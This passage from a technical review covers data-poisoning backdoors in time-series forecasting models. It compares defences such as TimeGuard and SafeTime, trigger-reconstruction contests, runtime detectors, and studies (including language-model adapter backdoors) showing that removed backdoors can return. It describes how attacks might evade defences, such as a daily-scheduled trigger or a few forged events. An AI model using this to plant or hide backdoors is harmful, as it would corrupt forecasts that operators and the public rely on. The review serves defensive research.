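TimeGuard relies on poisoned windows resembling each other. Obioma and colleagues tested this by adding a different stretch of natural-looking variation to every copy of BackTime's trigger and target. On FEDformer with PEMS03, the attack's success rate after TimeGuard rose from 13.9% with a little variation to 87.3% with four times as much. The undefended attack still succeeded 92% of the time at the higher level, so a backdoor can be strong even when the poisoned windows don't closely resemble each other. SafeTime held the rate at 11.0%.

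The difference comes from how each method compares events. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the shared shape, two poisoned windows have a correlation of only about 0.2, and many unrelated clean windows will match each other more closely. The correlation between a poisoned window and the shared shape is about 0.45, and SafeTime averages such matches over many events, so the noise largely cancels.

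Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that poison resembling common patterns is a problem. If the attacker's target looks like an ordinary steady rise, TimeGuard has to exclude many genuine rises or keep some forged ones. In their tests on PEMS03, an upward-trend target caused no trouble, with an FDER of 0.834 under BackTime, but an up-and-down target reduced the score to 0.709. SafeTime worked well on Electricity, where a channel's readings often match closely from one day to the next.

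However, SafeTime may miss an event that an attacker plants at the same three times every day, because it shifts its comparisons by whole days. Every shifted comparison would land on another forged event, so the excess recurrence would be close to zero, and the first step would not treat a daily event as unusual. The training part of PEMS03 covers about 54 days, which allows roughly 160 events, or 1% of all time steps. BackTime succeeded on 81% of tests at that rate without a defence. The adaptive attackers didn't try this daily schedule. If the forecaster also receives the time as an input, the resulting backdoor might work only at those times of day.

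SafeTime is untested on series without a daily cycle, because all five of its datasets have one. Daily exchange rates have no time of day to match, so SafeTime's test would have no way to separate natural repetition from forged. Nguyen and colleagues did test TimeGuard on daily exchange rates for eight countries. It averaged an FDER of 0.777, but on TimesNet it scored only 0.518 and raised clean error by 24%.

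Weakly related channels are mainly a problem for SafeTime's relabelling, which estimates a channel's values from the other channels. On the traffic and Electricity data, the other channels explain more than 92% of the variance of a typical channel. On Weather, they explain less than 50% for four of the 21 channels. SafeTime removed the DEBA-MTS backdoor there, but it flagged 15 channels, nine of them wrongly, and FEDformer's clean error tripled from 10.1 to 30.3. With only one channel, SafeTime would have nothing to estimate from. TimeGuard doesn't have this limitation because it never reconstructs values.

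SafeTime also assumes that the attacker altered a minority of channels. It usually still worked when half were attacked, leaving an implanted effect of at most 0.093 in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and architecture. In the other, PatchTST on Electricity, it found only one of the 160 attacked channels and left an effect of 0.949. TimeGuard reduced the effect to 0.007 in that case but did much worse than SafeTime on average. If every channel is suspect, SafeTime has no trusted channels from which to rebuild the others. TimeGuard can still run. With all 358 PEMS03 channels poisoned, it raised average target error from 13.0 to 25.3, with an FDER of 0.748, but target error on SimpleTM reached only 13.9.

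### Both require training again

Both methods train a new forecaster from scratch on the training series the defender received, so neither can repair an existing model. With TimeGuard, training on PEMS03 took 3,372 seconds, 1.58 times as long as usual. On GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 channels, training took 3.53 times as long as usual, and SimpleTM's error on clean data rose by 22%.

SafeTime repairs each dataset once, and any number of forecasters can then train on the repaired data at the usual speed. The repair took about 13 minutes on one CPU core for PEMS03. In the same tests, TimeGuard added about 14 minutes of GPU time per model. The difference matters to an agency that trains several forecasters on one series or retrains them often. A company that bought a finished forecaster without its training data can use neither method and has to rely on post-training repairs such as fine-tuning.

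## How can a defender tell that the backdoor is gone, and will it stay gone?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean error before and after a repair, but not target error or the implanted effect. The defender can still look for the backdoor in two main ways, by reconstructing the trigger from the model or by watching for triggered inputs while the model is in use. Neither method can yet confirm that a forecaster is free of a backdoor like BackTime's. Tests on other kinds of model show that a backdoor that seems gone can return after a little more training on poisoned data.

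### Clean error is a poor guide

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the developers of BadTime, the attack on long forecasts. In their scenario, a company sends its data to an outside firm for training, and the attacker controls that firm. Xiang and colleagues let the company repair the model it gets back, using part of its own clean data. They scored each repair by

removal rate = (target error after repair − target error before repair) ÷ (target error of a clean model − target error before repair)

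The table gives average removal rates for TimesNet. A rate of 0% means the backdoor is intact, and 100% means triggered forecasts are as far from the target as a clean model's. ETTh1 is an hourly counterpart of ETTm1.

| Dataset | Defence | 5% of training data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Fine-tuning | 52.0 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| ETTh1 | Fine-pruning | 67.9 | 75.4 | 86.5 | 96.3 |
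| ETTm1 | Fine-tuning | 18.0 | 28.9 | 57.1 | 85.7 |
| ETTm1 | Fine-pruning | 53.5 | 69.4 | 81.0 | 98.2 |
| Weather | Fine-tuning | 19.5 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 94.5 |
| Weather | Fine-pruning | 20.5 | 30.0 | 47.9 | 62.0 |

Clean error doesn't reliably show whether a backdoor is gone. Every repair left clean error within 0.05 of a clean model's, whether it had removed a fifth of the backdoor or nearly all of it. That margin is fairly wide, since TimesNet's clean error on Weather is only about 0.25. But even before any repair, the Weather model with the backdoor had a lower clean error (0.233) than the model trained on clean data (0.245).

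The table also gives evidence on whether pruning adds anything to fine-tuning. In the thirteen-defence study it added little, possibly because the stopping rule ended the pruning too early. Xiang and colleagues pruned the least active 90% of the hidden units in the network's last block. This alone removed only 12% to 34% of the backdoor, but with 5% clean data on ETTm1, pruning before fine-tuning raised the removal rate from 18% to 54%. On Weather, heavy pruning did harm when the company had at least 10% of the data.

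A defender who doesn't have the attacker's trigger can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the planned repair and measure target error on the known trigger. This would help the defender choose settings, but it wouldn't show that the attacker's backdoor is gone, because the same repair can affect two backdoors differently. On PEMS03, for example, the same fine-tuning raised target error much more under the Random attack than under BackTime.

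### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the trigger could insert it and see what the model predicts. The largest test of this idea on forecasting models is the Trojan Horse Hunt, a competition that the European Space Agency ran from May to August 2025 on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński et al., 2025) describes the task, and *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy et al., 2026) reports the results.

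The data were three channels of telemetry from one space mission, covering 14 years at ten-minute intervals. The organisers trained a clean N-HiTS forecaster, which predicts the next 400 readings from the last 400. They made 45 altered copies by fine-tuning it, nearly all on data containing a trigger. Each trigger was a 75-step pattern added to the readings of one or more channels, and the backdoor made the model repeat that pattern in its forecast. Participants received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 copies. They knew how long the triggers were and that the models would repeat them, but not what shapes they had.

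The score is the average error between the submitted trigger and the real one across 225 points (75 steps on three channels), so a perfect answer scores 0. The error at each point is divided by the real trigger's range, extended to include zero, and capped at 1. An answer of all zeros scored 0.173, which seems good only because 17 of the 30 triggers used for the final ranking occupied a single channel, so zero was correct for the other two.

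The organisers' own method, adapted from Neural Cleanse, scored 0.150, barely better than a blank answer. Of the 217 teams, half beat the blank answer and about a third beat the organisers' method. The winner scored 0.044 and came close to the true shape of most triggers, including a random oscillation that nobody could have guessed. The winning method worked as follows:

1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, in different channels.
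2. Make small changes to the best one, such as shifting or stretching it.
3. Refine it by gradient descent.
4. Replace the candidate with the change it causes in the forecast, and repeat.
5. Set channels with only tiny values to zero.

The first three steps look for the candidate trigger δ that minimises

−‖change in forecast‖ ÷ (‖change in forecast − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

This is lowest when δ changes the forecast a lot and the change resembles δ. The fourth step uses the same property. If the model repeats its trigger exactly, inserting the true trigger changes the forecast by that same trigger, so replacing the trigger with the change in the forecast leaves it unchanged. A candidate that is nearly right may move closer to the true trigger with each replacement.

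Both ideas fail for BackTime, whose seven-step target has a different shape from its four-step trigger. The defender would have to look for any small change in recent readings that has an unusual effect, but a healthy forecaster also responds to recent readings. IMS's search for a substitute trigger may have had the same problem. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that the leading methods would not scale well to unknown trigger lengths, varying delays and more complex links between trigger and response. They recommend BackTime and BadTime for future competitions.

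Nguyen and colleagues object that the competition assumes a clean dataset and a clean model with the same architecture. The objection applies only partly to the winning methods, because the formulas that the top two teams used to judge candidates involve clean data and the suspect model, but not the clean model. A clean model would still help in interpreting the results, because a pattern that changes both models' forecasts equally is probably part of ordinary forecasting. An operator checking an update to a trusted forecaster could use the old version for this, but a company that bought its only model from a stranger has nothing to compare it with.

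Of the 45 models, the most relevant to a defender checking a repair is the one with no backdoor, which the organisers had fine-tuned on clean data. It puzzled many teams. The winner's method correctly found no trigger, but the second-placed team entered zeros by hand after its search repeatedly failed to converge. One clean model is too few to estimate how often these searches would report a trigger that doesn't exist or miss a weakened one. Even a real response may be harmless. Kotowski and colleagues point out that an apparent trigger could be a new sequence of spacecraft commands followed by its normal effect, so an expert has to judge what the search finds.

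Reconstruction is fast enough for a model that changes rarely. The winning method took 13 hours for all 45 models, or about 17 minutes each, and the runner-up took about an hour in total.

### Watching for triggers in use

A defender who can't confirm a repair could leave a detector running beside the forecaster. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three detectors from image classification:

- STRIP, as mentioned earlier, mixes the input with many clean examples. A trigger in a picture tends to force the same class whatever else the picture shows, so an output that hardly varies is suspicious.
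- TeCo corrupts the input in several ways, such as adding noise or blur, and records how much of each corruption it takes to change the predicted class. Clean pictures withstand the different corruptions about equally well, while triggered pictures withstand some much better than others.
- IBD-PSC enlarges some of the model's internal parameters and runs the same input again. Confidence in a clean prediction tends to fall, while a triggered prediction stays confident.

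The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, averaged over three forecasters. Without a detector, 200 forecasts took 2.3 to 2.5 seconds.

| Dataset | Detector | Random | BackTime | Seconds for 200 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 | 278 |
| PEMS03 | TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 | 38 |
| PEMS03 | IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 | 10 |
| Weather | STRIP | 0.300 | 0.497 | 198 |
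| Weather | TeCo | 0.581 | 0.547 | 25 |
| Weather | IBD-PSC | 0.317 | 0.390 | 10 |
| ETTm1 | STRIP | 0.490 | 0.477 | 205 |
| ETTm1 | TeCo | 0.614 | 0.524 | 25 |
| ETTm1 | IBD-PSC | 0.378 | 0.486 | 10 |

The best detection result against BackTime is an AUROC of 0.547. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs would catch only about 7% of triggered ones. For a system that forecasts every five minutes, that threshold would raise about 14 false alarms a day on clean inputs.

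All three detectors rely on a trigger overriding the rest of the input, but in a forecaster the trigger may only add a hump to the ordinary forecast. In that case, when STRIP mixes in another history, the ordinary part of the forecast changes whether or not a trigger is present.

Scores far below 0.5 mean that a detector ranked triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. IBD-PSC did so in all six tests, possibly because enlarging a forecaster's parameters also enlarges the hump, so that triggered forecasts change more instead of less. With its rule reversed, IBD-PSC would score 0.62 to 0.68 under the Random attack, better than TeCo on every dataset, but only 0.51 to 0.61 under BackTime. Someone would still have to test the reversed rule on new data.

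The detectors increased running time by a factor of 4 to 111. Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time systems, but even STRIP took only 1.4 seconds per forecast, which is fast enough for a system that forecasts every five minutes. For such systems, the detectors' accuracy is a bigger problem than their speed.

General anomaly detectors have done little better in attack developers' tests of their own backdoors. Lin and colleagues tested BackTime with two detectors, USAD and GDN, which later studies reused. *Beyond Immediate Activation* reports scores of 0.49 to 0.53 for USAD on traffic data poisoned by TDBA, and 0.53 to 0.57 on the same datasets poisoned by BackTime. It includes no attempt to repair a model.

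Xiang and colleagues ran both detectors on inputs containing BadTime's trigger and found average scores between 0.44 and 0.63. The same detectors scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on a crude shift of three standard deviations at the same positions, so they were working. BackTime was easier to detect in these tests, with scores of about 0.60 to 0.80 on three of the electricity-transformer datasets. Even the highest of these scores was of little practical use, because at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean points, GDN caught only 5.8% of the poisoned ones.

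### Backdoors that come back

A repaired model can pass every available test and still relearn the backdoor unusually quickly. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed this for image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, including classifiers repaired with their own earlier method, FST. They trained each repaired model for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. Attack success rose again to an average of about 82% in models repaired by adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in those repaired with FST. It stayed low in a classifier that had never had the backdoor but received the same training, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of the original backdoor.

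The two-weight forecaster suggests what that could be. Suppose a repair has reduced the backdoor weight b to zero but left the trigger detector r working, and 1% of the windows in the next update pair the full trigger with the hump. With the same step size and the same faint response to clean windows as before, 1,000 steps restore about 32 vehicles of the original 40-vehicle hump, whereas fine-tuning took 11,500 steps to remove nine-tenths of it. A forecaster that had never been poisoned would also have to learn the detector.

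In Min and colleagues' tests, one repair did keep attack success low after the extra training. It fine-tuned models on images that contained the real trigger but had the correct labels, which moved the models further from their poisoned state than other repairs did. This normally requires knowing the trigger, but SafeTime's relabelling does something similar for forecasters. Forecasters trained this way might therefore resist relearning the backdoor better than fine-tuned ones, though this is only an inference from image models.

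More recent studies have found the same weakness in larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tested models that answer questions about images.

In that 2026 work, fine-pruned models regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples, while models repaired with the researchers' own method, OrthoPurify, resisted this for longer. The comparison included no model that was clean from the start, so it can't show whether the old backdoor returned or the models learned a new one.

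*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) included a clean model as a control. It studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a language model. After one pass over five poisoned examples, attack success returned to between 91.7% and 100% for most repair methods, including fine-pruning, but was 0% for the clean model. After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100%. The leftover backdoor therefore saved the attacker one pass, which matters only if the attacker can't poison the model a little more.

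Attackers may not need further training to revive a backdoor. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors in repaired classifiers by changing only the inputs. Dunnett and colleagues ran this kind of test on IMS and found that attack success stayed below 50% in half of the cases. FT-SAM was about as vulnerable as IMS.

There is no known published test of whether backdoors return in forecasters after removal. Such a test would give the same update to a repaired forecaster and to one that was never poisoned, and compare the backdoor's effect in the two models after each pass. It should also include an update on clean data alone, because the studies above show backdoors returning after training on poisoned data, not after clean training alone.

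### Models that are regularly retrained

Whether a backdoor stays gone matters in forecasting because operators update many models as the data changes. Traffic patterns shift, and spacecraft enter new phases of their missions. Kotowski and colleagues note that operators must retrain or fine-tune telemetry models regularly, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them.

An agency that trains each new model from scratch discards the earlier repair along with the old weights. If the forged readings are still in its archive, the new model will learn the backdoor again. To prevent this, the agency would have to clean both old and new readings, as SafeTime does for training targets, or use a defence such as TimeGuard in every training run.

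An agency that updates its existing model keeps the repair, but also keeps anything that remains of the backdoor. Clean updates should do no harm and may slowly weaken what remains, as further fine-tuning does in the two-weight forecaster. Poisoned updates could revive the backdoor, perhaps with only a few forged events. A week of five-minute readings gives about 2,000 windows, and each BackTime event puts the full trigger and at least part of the target into seven of them. Three forged events would therefore affect about 1% of the windows, the share used in the example above. Nobody has measured whether so few events would revive a backdoor in a real forecaster.

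Techniques that stop a model from forgetting during updates could help a backdoor persist. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), which studies image models that learn a series of tasks, warns that preserving what a model has learned can also preserve a backdoor, while aggressive removal can damage useful knowledge. The same conflict applies to a traffic forecasting model that must retain last winter's patterns while learning this summer's.

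Regular updates have one advantage for the defender, who can compare each new model with earlier versions. An operator that trusts last month's model can run it and the new model on the same histories with small changes added, and look for changes that move only the new forecast. This is close to the security check that the Trojan Horse Hunt simulates. The comparison would miss a backdoor already in the older version, so the operator needs at least one version trained on data the attacker could not have reached.
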